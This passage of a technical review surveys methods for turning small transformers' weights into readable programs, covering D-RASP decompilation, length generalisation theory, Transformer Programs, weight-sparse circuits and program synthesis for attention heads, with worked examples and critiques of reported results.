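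Huang and colleagues motivate the assumption with *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). Baroni and colleagues took the four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the divisor with its average value in one normalisation block after another, training the model briefly after each replacement. On a filtered collection of texts, where losses were about 2.4 to 2.8, the finished models had a prediction loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model. A small gap remained however long they trained. The largest model also became extremely overconfident on a few unusual sequences, which raised its average loss on the unfiltered texts from 2.4 to 130.

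This shows that language models can learn to work without the division, but not that an unmodified model already does, and some of the results suggest it doesn't. Replacing all the divisors at once broke the models beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues also estimated each head's direct effect on the correct token's score in the original GPT-2 Small, holding the last divisor at its value from the actual run. The average error was about half the size of the average effect.

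In the decompilation experiments, Huang and colleagues learn only the fixed divisors and the pruning, without fine-tuning the model in this way. They check whether the result still agrees with the original model, so they test linearity on each model separately.

### Simplifying the program

Nobody ever wrote out the 16-million-line program. The simplification starts from a compact graph of components and expands only the parts that survive:

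1. Prune components. This step uses trainable gates, as in edge pruning. A removed connection delivers a learned constant vector, the same at every position, where Bhaskar and colleagues used activations from a corrupted prompt.
2. Expand the surviving connections into paths and prune again. At this stage the method also tries to split each MLP into a sum of functions that take one variable each.
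3. Prune individual `select` statements, or reduce them to the version that depends only on the key.
4. Replace the remaining tables and functions with simple ones from a library, wherever agreement stays high enough.

The method repeats the pruning with different penalties on size and keeps the shortest program that agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs.

Splitting an MLP makes it easier to read but isn't always possible. It failed on a model that had to recognise strings of a's of even length, written (aa)*. In the extracted program, an MLP operation takes the current position and the position of the start token, and allows the string to end if the distance between them is even. If this operation were a sum g + h, where g depends on the current position, h depends on the start position, and a positive result allows the end, the sum would have to be positive when both positions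 are even or both are odd, and negative when one is even and the other odd. But the two positive results would add up to g(even) + g(odd) + h(even) + h(odd), and so would the two negative results, which is a contradiction.

The library includes tables for "same token", "one position back", "every third position" and "the start token". Its functions include one that leaves a variable unchanged and one that "hardens" it by setting the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. To test a function, the method fits a matrix that maps the function's output onto the MLP's, substitutes the result, and measures agreement again.

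Most operations in the published programs had no match in the library of primitives, which replaced 34% of the selectors, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations. The method makes the remaining tables sparser and pushes their entries towards whole numbers, and a person then reads them as heat maps. For the remaining MLP operations, a person looks at sample inputs and their outputs, which is a form of activation inspection, except that the values are labelled.

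### Experiments on 28 tasks

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, each on a single task. The models had one, two or four layers, up to four heads per layer, and streams of up to 256 numbers. The researchers trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a model as generalising if its output was entirely correct for at least 90% of inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. For each task, they kept the model that generalised best.

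The 11 algorithmic tasks included sorting, copying, counting and binary addition. The other 17 tasks used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. In these, the model had to predict which symbols could legally come next at each position. Success meant a match accuracy of at least 0.9 on random inputs of up to 150 tokens.

| | Models that generalised | Of these, decompiled | Models that did not | Of these, decompiled |
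|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the nine languages were very easy. The program for strings of only 1s is a constant, and two other languages need only a table of which symbol may follow which, without any attention.

The three-line program for the most frequent letter came from two different models. One had a single layer, and its full translation has 56 lines. The other had four layers, and its translation is the one with 16,201,616 lines. The second model's attention maps cover 16 heads and would not show that a uniform average from a single head is enough. All ten models trained with the one-layer architecture, each from a different random seed, yielded the same program.

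### Sorting by finding the next number

In the sorting task, a model reads a list of distinct numbers and a separator, then writes the list in order followed by an end token (EOS). A model with one layer and one head gave this program:

```
1  s1         = select(q=token, k=token, op=(table))
2  a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3  new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
4  logits1    = project(new_a1, op=(inp==out))
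5  prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The table in line 1 gives the highest scores to keys slightly larger than the query, and the scores fall as the gap widens. The model should sort 10, 15, 4, 9 into 4, 9, 10, 15. Suppose it has just written 4, and 9 scores 5, 10 scores 4, and every other token it can attend to scores 0 (the actual values differ, but the pattern is the same). The softmax gives 0.71 of the weight to 9 and 0.26 to 10. Line 3 hardens this mixture, so the next number is 9.

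The first and last steps are special cases. The separator's row in the table favours small numbers, so the output starts with 4. After 15 there is no larger number, so the attention spreads out, and line 3 turns the spread-out mixture into a high score for EOS.

The trained model outputs one number at a time, so at each step it only has to find the number that follows its last output in sorted order. The sorting program that Lindner and colleagues compiled with Tracr instead computes every number's position in the sorted list.

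An attention map for a few lists would probably suggest this rule, because the model has only one head. The program also gives a score for every pair of numbers, whether or not they occurred together in a sample, and a measure of how much of the behaviour these scores explain. The program agreed with the model on 95% of inputs after pruning and on 90% after all the simplifications. It is larger than its five lines suggest, because the table covers 150 numbers and so has more than 22,500 entries, and line 3 is still a fitted network that Huang and colleagues interpreted from examples.

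### Brackets nested four deep

Another model learned strings of matching brackets in which a opens, b closes and at most four brackets are open at once. Its program, shown here with descriptive names for the variables, has no selectors at all:

```
1  shares     = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2  legal      = element_wise_op(shares)
3  scores     = project(legal, op=(inp==out))
4  prediction = sigmoid(scores)
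```

The sigmoid scores each symbol separately because several can be legal at once. Line 1 computes the shares of a, b and BOS among the tokens so far. Averaging loses the number of tokens, but BOS occurs exactly once, so the depth equals (share of a − share of b) / share of BOS.

| String so far | BOS | a | b | Depth | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a, EOS |
| aa | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | a, b |
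| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | b |
| aaaabb | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 2 | a, b |
| aaaabbbb | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0 | a, EOS |

Huang and colleagues inferred from sample inputs to line 2 that a is legal if the depth is below 4, b if it is above 0, and EOS if it is exactly 0. The program agreed with the model on 99% of inputs.

This rule predicts that the model will accept some illegal strings, which the match accuracy does not test. The string "ba" is illegal because it closes a bracket before opening one, but it contains one a and one b, so the rule gives it a depth of 0 and allows it to end. All the training and test strings were legal, so the model was never trained to reject strings like this. A researcher who had seen only the model's perfect test scores might assume that it checks the order of the brackets, but one who had read the program would have a reason to test "ba".

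A third example compares two stages of the same training run. The task was to copy strings in which tokens could repeat but each pair of neighbours occurred only once, so the model had to match the last two tokens it had written. After 3,300 steps, the program used one selector to match the current token and another to match the previous one, and the correct position scored high on both. The finished model instead used an MLP to combine three neighbouring tokens into one variable, with over 4,000 possible values, and matched on that. Both models were more than 99% accurate at the longest lengths, so accuracy alone did not reveal the change. Splitting the MLP worked on the earlier model but failed on the finished one, which suggests that pruning did not create the difference.

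### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues concentrate on length because *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), also led by Huang, made the conjecture more precise with C-RASP (counting RASP), a language that Yang and Chiang had introduced.

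A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, compare weighted sums of such counts, and combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". For the brackets, it can require that the number of a's equals the number of b's at the end, and that the number of positions where the b's so far outnumber the a's is zero. Unlike the extracted program, it would reject "ba". No C-RASP program can decide whether the number of 1s is even for strings of every length, and transformers are known to do poorly on this parity task when strings are longer than those they were trained on.

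The 2024 paper proves that transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program, under an idealised account of learning. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, that account considers a sequence of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that converges on one algorithm. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee anything about a particular model trained on inputs of length up to 50. The evidence for the converse, that transformers fail to generalise when no such program exists, is mainly experimental.

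*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an apparent counterexample. Once parity is restricted to strings with at most 50 a's, C-RASP can express it by listing the possible even counts (0, 2, 4 and so on), but transformers still don't generalise on it.

Generalisation depends on the size of the program as well as its existence. For two restricted forms of C-RASP, the number of training strings sufficient for generalisation provably grows at most exponentially with the size of the smallest program. A program for parity up to a limit k needs a case for every even number up to k, so its bound is exponential in k. A program that checks whether there are more than k a's only has to store k, which takes a few digits, so its bound grows much more slowly. In experiments, transformers generalised much better on tasks of the second kind.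 But these are upper bounds, so parity up to a limit may need fewer examples. For C-RASP as a whole, no algorithm can compute a bound on the training length required.

All these results connect tasks with behaviour, but they don't show whether a model that generalises is actually running the short program. Decompilation is meant to test this. D-RASP programs that don't use `pos`, round their values to a fixed precision and restrict the numbers in their tables can compute exactly the functions that C-RASP can. Some of the extracted programs do use `pos`, so this result doesn't cover them.

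### When decompilation fails

None of the six best models that failed to generalise yielded a program. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a finding about those models, which probably have no short program. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) states as a general result that the method cannot decompile models that do not generalise to longer inputs.

In the main experiments, every failure occurred at the first stage of pruning, where no version with fixed divisors agreed with the model on 90% of inputs. These failures show that the models depend on layer normalisation, but not that their algorithms are long. The researchers therefore repeated the first stage with the original normalisation. Most of the failed models still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90% agreement, which supports the researchers' interpretation that the algorithms are long.

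The results on formal languages are harder to reconcile with it. The method failed to decompile five models that were perfect at the longest lengths. One of them had learned brackets nested up to three deep. A short D-RASP program for that task certainly exists, because changing the 4 to a 3 in the rule above gives one. The model may solve the task in a way that needs the division, or it may run something close to the short program and the method missed it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a short program if the normalisation isn't linear or the MLPs can't be split, but describe this as uncommon. Still, the method failed on five of 14 generalising models, so a failure on a formal language is weak evidence about whether the model has a simple algorithm.

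One of the five has a theoretical explanation. C-RASP can't express its language, which consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that end with a 0 followed only by 2s. *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) attributes transformers' persistent errors on an equivalent task to this limitation. The model's perfect score is therefore surprising, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their random test strings included too few hard cases.

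Whether a model can be decompiled also depends on the range of input lengths. A model normally counts as decompiled only if a program reproduces its behaviour, including its mistakes, at lengths up to 150. Six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor beyond length 100 were retested with matching required only up to length 50. Three could then be decompiled, while the other three still had match accuracies close to zero once the divisors were fixed. So at least some models that fail to generalise have a compact program for the inputs they handle well. These programs don't reproduce the models' errors on longer inputs, so they can't explain them.

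Training ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, with different random seeds, weakened the connection further. For five tasks, as many models generalised as could be decompiled. The other three were:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Copying with unique pairs | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Reversing a list | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

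So at least three of the decompiled models did not generalise, which contradicts the statement in Bakalova's post. Generalisation and decompilability tend to occur together, but a model can have either one without the other.

### The remaining tenth

A match accuracy of 0.9 means different things for different tasks, depending on how many output positions each task scores. If a program reproduces the model's sorting of 50-number lists nine times out of ten, and its errors are independent across positions, it matches the model at about 99.8% of positions. The majority task scores only one position, so a program with the same match accuracy would differ from the model on one answer in ten.

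The threshold matters more because the method picks the shortest program above 0.9, which favors leaving out anything that affects only a few inputs. The sorting model was nearly always right, but its final program sorted only 90% of lists correctly, so the model must do something on the rest that the program doesn't. Huang and colleagues report overall rates of agreement, so readers can't tell whether the differences are scattered or concentrated in one kind of list.

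Replacing tables with primitives can also reduce agreement. Average agreement stayed at 95%, but the program for one counting model fell from 94% to 86%, and one for interleaved majority votes fell from 92% to 80%. Both count as successes because they passed before this step. For each of these two tasks, the final program from a second model stayed above 90%.

Even perfect agreement between a program and a model wouldn't show which algorithm the model uses, since any correct program agrees with a model that makes no mistakes. There is more reason to think the extracted programs describe the model's algorithm than an arbitrary correct program does, since they come from the model's weights. But the simplification adds learned constants, refitted MLPs and library functions, and the final score measures only how well the program's predictions match the model's.

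### Language models

Huang and colleagues did not apply the method to a language model. They think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short RASP program, because its training text is so varied, but that it might contain short programs for particular tasks. Their main reason for suggesting this is that earlier researchers found induction heads in language models, and these work the same way as the program Huang and colleagues extracted for copying lists of distinct tokens.

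The method faces several practical obstacles. It supports position vectors like GPT-2's, but most current models use rotary embeddings. A complete translation of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would have about 6 × 10^32 lines by the formula above. The staged pruning avoids writing them all out, but it depends on the first stage removing most connections. Tables that relate every token to every other would also be as unwieldy as the expanded weight matrices of Elhage and colleagues.

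Layer normalisation may be the easiest obstacle to remove. The versions of GPT-2 that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned have fixed divisors, so they satisfy the theorem's assumption exactly. A program extracted from one of them would describe the fine-tuned model, and researchers would have to check separately whether it also described the original GPT-2.

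## Models trained so that they can be read as programs

Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 until it met one assumption of the D-RASP translation. A more drastic approach is to restrict a model from the start of training so that whatever it learns can be expressed in a readable language, and nobody has to guess what the variables are. But such models are harder to train and often less capable, and even an exact program can be too long to follow.

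### Transformer Programs

Tracr compiles programs that people write. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, instead trained a transformer under similar constraints and printed what it had learned as Python code. The constraints are:

- Every variable has its own part of the residual stream, and each component writes a new variable instead of adding to an old one.
- Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value.
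- Each head has a rule that pairs every query value with a single key value. If several positions match, the head takes the nearest. If none matches, it takes the start token.

The simplest example is a model with two heads that reads alternating letters and numbers, ending with a letter. If that letter has occurred before, the model should output the number that followed it, so the answer for a1b2b2a is 1. After training, the first head's rule paired each position with the one before it, and the head copied the token it found there:

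| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of head 1 | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The second head used the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key. At the final a, it selects the position where head 1 wrote a, and copies the token there, which is 1. This is the induction circuit again, but here gradient descent found it and a converter printed it. With simplified names, part of the code is:

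```
def rule_2(token, head_1_output):
    if token in {"a"}:
        return head_1_output == "a"
    if token in {"b"}:
        return head_1_output == "b"
    ...
```

Larger models also have numerical heads, which count matching positions, and MLPs that act as lookup tables with two inputs. A final classifier gives every variable a learned weight for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. These weights are decimal numbers in a separate table, so the printed code does not contain the whole program.

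Gradient descent requires quantities that change smoothly, but the choice of which variable to read is discrete. During training, the model therefore uses a weighted mixture of the options, with some random noise. A setting called the temperature controls how even the mixture is. Without the noise, two options that score 2 and 1 get weights of 0.58 and 0.42 at a temperature of 3, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at 0.1. The temperature starts high and is lowered during training. At the end, the converter keeps only the top option for each choice.

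Friedman and colleagues tested the method on Weiss and colleagues' RASP tasks, with inputs of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. Five of the seven programs exceeded 99% accuracy. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks. Their lead exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer inputs and a larger vocabulary. The researchers blame the training method more than the language, because for many of these tasks they could hand-write a perfect program that training failed to find.

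The learned programs don't look much like human ones. One sorting program, with over 99% accuracy, was about 300 lines long without the classifier weights. One of its heads searches for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones, which is a reasonable heuristic for sorted lists rather than a sorting procedure. A RASP programmer would compare tokens with "less than", but the learned programs' attention rules allow only one key value per query value, so they can't easily express that comparison. Friedman and colleagues tried rules with several key values and found the programs about as accurate but harder to understand.

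They also trained a program to label names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. It scored 76.1 on F1, which counts both missed names and false alarms, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary small transformer and 66.2 for always giving each word its most common label. The researchers could see from the code and classifier weights that a preceding word such as "at" or "In" made the label "location" more likely than "organisation".

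### The adaptive version

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) makes three changes. As the temperature falls, training moves to a function that can give options a weight of exactly zero. Each attention head can blend its all-or-nothing rule with a graded score, and a learned gate sets the proportions according to how uncertain the rule's selection is. Numerical heads also receive positional information, so they can work with fractions as well as whole counts.

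| Task | Accuracy, 2023 original | Accuracy and lines, original method rerun | Accuracy and lines, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79% | 99.74%, 859 | 99.99%, 779 |
| Count each token | 100% | 99.94%, 199 | 99.95%, 189 |
| Count tokens with the same count | 98.40% | 66.78%, 586 | 91.81%, 513 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 99.98%, 945 | 99.86%, 895 |
| Rank by frequency | 75.69% | 76.44%, 1,334 | 80.80%, 894 |
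| Brackets, one type | 99.30% | 99.69%, 1,297 | 99.93%, 1,086 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09% | 97.98%, 1,316 | 98.14%, 1,065 |

The adaptive programs are shorter on every task. Their largest gain in accuracy, on counting tokens with the same count, is measured against a rerun of the original method that scored poorly, and the adaptive result is still below what Friedman and colleagues had reported. A line of code may also be harder to interpret, because a head that blends a rule with a graded score no longer makes a true-or-false selection.

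In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) built their own version of the adaptive method and did not reproduce the gain on ranking. Their version averaged 64.98% over five training runs, against 81.78% for the original method. It may differ from Lai-Dang and colleagues' version in ways that matter, but the advantage is evidently not robust.

### What the printed code explains

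The accuracies in the table are for single output tokens, but Lee and colleagues also measured accuracy on complete answers. With standard training, the program they selected for ranking by frequency got 82.89% of tokens right but only 16.45% of complete answers. The one they selected for adding one- or two-digit numbers got 75.12% of tokens and 2.73% of complete answers right. Larger models and altered training data raised accuracy on complete answers to 57.60% for ranking and 76.30% for addition, although the ranking test also used a different mix of inputs.

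A program can answer every input in a test sample correctly and still contain an error. One program for counting how many times each token appears passed every test, but a solver (a tool that searches for inputs that violate a specification) found that it failed on seven copies of 4. It output 6 at each position instead of 7. The code showed that an attention head had counted to seven correctly, but the classifier had columns only for the answers 1 to 6 because no training example had required a 7.

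Lee and colleagues then ran a second model of the same design on all 335,922 permitted inputs. It failed on 42 of them, so a uniform random sample of 2,000 inputs would have about a 78% chance of missing every failure. Six failures required the answer 7. The other 36 contained a value that occurred six times, and 6 was an available answer, so the missing column was only part of the problem. After the researchers added examples with high counts and retrained the model from five random starting points, all five models were right on every input. The same kind of repair worked poorly for sorting, where about 30 retraining runs produced one model without errors.

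Ranking by frequency was harder to diagnose. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should list 4, 3, 1 but gives 4, 4, 1. The classifier scores for the second place were:

| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The count of 4s, which is correct | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Everything else | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| Total | 7.3 | 14.4 |

A correct count thus leads to a wrong answer because of its classifier weights. This explains one error, but the whole program has 96 attention heads and MLPs and 2,145 lines. It reproduces the finished model exactly, so it is faithful by construction. Lee and colleagues could trace any value through the code, as a programmer can with a debugger, but they did not recover the program's overall algorithm.

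Rounding the mixtures to single choices can also destroy a good solution. Partway through training, one addition model that still used mixtures got 90.50% of complete answers right. The program extracted from that checkpoint got the answer digits right on 14.16% of inputs. After further training, the final model reached 56.12%, still far below the earlier peak.

### Separating routing from arithmetic

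Lookup tables suit small sets of symbols but not measurements such as speed or height. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer, whose residual stream is a list of ordinary numbers. Attention only moves numbers between positions, with each head copying one number unchanged from one position. The MLPs do the calculations, and each is split into small networks that normally read two numbers and write one. Training lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1, so the model ends up with definite choices of which numbers to read and where to attend.

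The researchers recover the program in three stages:

1. They run the model on validation data and compare each head's attention map with two kinds of pattern: a fixed distance back, and the largest or smallest value in a recent window.
2. They record inputs and outputs of each small network and use symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits data.
3. They start from the output, drop variables with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its rule or formula until only the input is left.

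One model had to say whether the current bit and the previous one differ. With duplicate variables merged, its extracted program was:

```
prev   = x, one position back
m      = 3.57 * (prev - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*m + 0.17*x + 0.17*prev
```

Multiplying this out gives roughly 0.01 + 0.99x + 0.99prev − 2.00(x × prev), which is close to the exact formula x + prev − 2(x × prev), which gives 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. The printed program is hard to recognise before this simplification. It was fitted to the network's behaviour rather than translated directly from its weights.

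The extracted programs scored 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, after rounding. The four exceptions were binary addition (0.99), balanced parentheses (0.98), a division task (0.67) and `magnetic`, a physics task (0.02). In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent neural networks, reached 1.00 on 21. The extracted programs were also tested on five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle, such as a moving average and the height of a falling object. Their root mean squared error on these ranged from 0.0000004 to 0.009. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search can't express, so these results don't show how often the method would work on an unselected task.

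Both the attention patterns and the formulas come from observed values, so this method is partly activation inspection. It works because each head in this architecture copies a single known number. In an ordinary transformer, an attention map shows which positions a head attends to but not what it copies. A pattern found on validation data could still fail on other inputs.

Changing the architecture also changes the program a model learns. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs from a model that outputs the larger of two numbers, it used an attention head to select the maximum instead of calculating it. Another model simulated a spring by the rule y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t), where x is the input and y the output. Without access to the two latest outputs, it learned y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1), which follows from applying the first rule twice. Researchers can therefore restrict the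 architecture to get a particular form of solution, but a program from a restricted model is poor evidence about how an unrestricted one does the same task.

Zhang and colleagues tested only small models. Each component handles only a few numbers at a time, so a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) kept much more of the ordinary transformer, including softmax attention and MLPs, but forced most weights to be zero. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell gradually from 100% to a target, which was about 0.1% for the sparsest models.

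Sparse weights give the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which the researchers call channels, a meaning that they lack in an ordinary model, where a rotated stream works just as well. Rotating a sparse model's stream would replace most of the zeros in its weights with other numbers, which would violate the sparsity constraint used in training. It is also hard to spread a concept over many channels when each neuron has only a few connections.

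To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they trained a set of switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the prediction loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation. A node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. A switched-off node is fixed at its average value over the training data. An edge is one nonzero weight. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall prediction loss. Disabling only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

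### Closing a quotation mark

Python strings can begin with a double or a single quotation mark and must end with the same kind. In the prompts for this task, an opening bracket and the quotation mark form one token, `("` or `('`. The model has to choose between `")` and `')`. Its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, built around these parts:

1. In the first MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron is positive for both `("` and `('`.
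2. In the same layer, a "quote type" neuron is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
3. In a later attention head, the key channel reads the detector, so the opening quotation mark has a high key.
4. The last token has a constant positive query, so the head attends to the position with the high key.
5. The head's value channel reads the quote type and copies it to the last position. A positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

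The remaining nodes are points where these parts read and write. If the opening token's attention score were 5 and three other tokens each scored 0, the head would give the opening token 98% of its attention and copy the quote type almost unchanged.

This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its main parts to the rest of the network. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. Gao and colleagues are confident of the mechanism for the task's prompts, and their description suggests a test on other prompts, in which an earlier string begins with the other kind of quotation mark. Both opening tokens would then have high keys, and the circuit would copy a mixture of the two types. Other components of the full model may prevent this, and a solver could search for such inputs systematically.

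### An attack derived from a circuit

A second circuit predicts whether a Python list closes with `]` or, if the list is inside another list, with `]]`. An attention head takes an equally weighted average, over all the tokens so far, of a signal that is active at each opening bracket. It writes the average into one channel, which the researchers call the list depth. A later head predicts `]]` if this value is high enough to draw more of the head's attention than a fixed alternative does.

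The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.15:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |

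Gao and colleagues predicted two errors from the circuit and then produced them in the model. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list twice. A long enough nested list made the complete model close the list only once, and the errors followed the value in the list-depth channel. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

The program that Huang and colleagues extracted for nested brackets also uses averages, but it divides by the start token's share, so the length cancels out. The OpenAI circuit doesn't make this correction. An attention map would show uniform attention in both cases, but the important difference is what the model does with the average afterwards.

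This is direct evidence that a small, readable graph can predict a failure on inputs unlike those used to find the graph. The graph may not have been necessary, though, because testers often try longer inputs and could have found the same weakness by running a dense model on long lists. Gao and colleagues did not compare their approach with such testing. The shared failure doesn't prove that dense models also average brackets, because other mechanisms could get worse with length.

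The circuit was also more complicated than its description. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out 59 other channels and neurons with another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without prompts for the task. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day.

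*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits chosen for a task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### The price, and the way back to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models to match the abilities of the best dense ones.

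They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one, matching the two layer by layer. They used translators called bridges to convert the internal values of one model into those of the other. They trained the sparse model and the bridges so that a run that starts in one model and finishes in the other would still give the dense model's predictions.

In one test, the researchers gave a four-layer dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They calculated the change that would make the sparse model's quote-type channel indicate a single quotation mark instead, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that detects lines needing a colon, such as those that begin with "while", made the dense model more likely to write a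 colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

These tests show that the sparse model can be used to find a direction that matters in the dense model. A probe on the dense model's own activations might find a similar direction with much less work, and Gao and colleagues call their results preliminary. To explain the dense model's computation, they would also have to show that the dense model connects its variables in the same way as the sparse circuit. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as refusing requests or deceiving users, which would take less work than explaining everything a model does.

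## Programs proposed by a learned system and then tested

Huang and colleagues obtained their D-RASP programs by translation, which starts from the model's weights. In program synthesis, a system instead guesses a program, and researchers run it alongside the model to see how well the two agree. The guess can come from any source, even a language model that has never seen the weights, and it can be much shorter than a translation. But the score is the only evidence that the program describes the model, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the score measures and on which inputs.

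### A decompiler trained on compiled programs

A network's weights and architecture determine its behaviour on every input. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) therefore asks why researchers don't train a model to turn weights into an interpretation. Training such a model requires many examples of networks paired with correct descriptions, and hardly any exist.

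Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, made their own examples with Tracr, the compiler that turns RASP programs into weights. They generated random programs like this:

1. Start a pool of variables that contains only `tokens` and `indices`.
2. Pick one of five RASP operations at random, favouring those that are common in hand-written programs.
3. Fill its inputs with variables of the right type from the pool, and add the result to the pool.
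4. When the pool is large enough, start removing variables as the program uses them. The last one left is the output.
5. Discard programs that Tracr can't compile correctly or quickly.

This gave about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, each with its compiled weights. Thurnherr and Riesen then trained a transformer to read the weight matrices, one matrix per input token, and write the program piece by piece. They tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In the easier test, they gave the transformer the correct program up to the piece it had to predict. In the harder test, they gave it its own output so far instead.

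| | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Runs without an error | 60% | 91% |
| Computes the same function as the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract combines the best results from both columns, reporting exact reproductions for over 30% of programs and functionally equivalent programs for over 70%. Only the harder test resembles real use, because nobody has the correct program for an unknown network. In the easier test, the decompiler got at least 68% of the pieces right in every program, and at least 90% right in about 85% of programs.

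Exact reproduction is too strict a measure because it counts equivalent programs as errors. In one case, the original program took the absolute value of a variable, while the decompiler's version replaced negative values with zero. The two programs were equivalent because the variable was a count and so never negative. The functional measure, however, may overstate the decompiler's performance. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% matched another program's outputs on 1,000 inputs, so the decompiler had probably trained on programs with the same function as many of the test programs.

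These results provide little evidence about trained transformers, whose weights, as Thurnherr and Riesen point out, are dense and unstructured. Their decompiler is also about a thousand times larger than the models it decompiles. With a compiled model, the proposed program can be checked by compiling it and comparing the resulting weights with the model's, and a perfect match proves that the program is right. A trained transformer's weights would not match the compiled form of any RASP program, so a wrong guess would be much harder to detect.

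### Writing Python for attention heads

A general-purpose language model needs no such training pairs, because it can already write code. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used one to write a Python function for every attention head in four models: BERT-base, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each function receives a sentence and returns a grid of attention weights. For a head that always attends to the first token, it could be as short as this:

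```
def predict_attention(sentence):
    tokens = tokenize(sentence)
    A = zeros(len(tokens), len(tokens))
    A[:, 0] = 1
    return tokens, A
```

The functions come from the following procedure:

1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record the head's attention weights.
2. Select the largest 2.5% of the weights and describe them in a prompt, as a list of which token attends to which and how strongly.
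3. Ask a language model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) for a function that reproduces the pattern on new sentences. The function may call libraries that analyse grammar.
4. Run the function and score it against the real attention weights. A function that crashes scores zero.
5. Show the language model the sentences on which its function did best and worst, and ask for a revision. Keep whichever version scores higher on held-out sentences.
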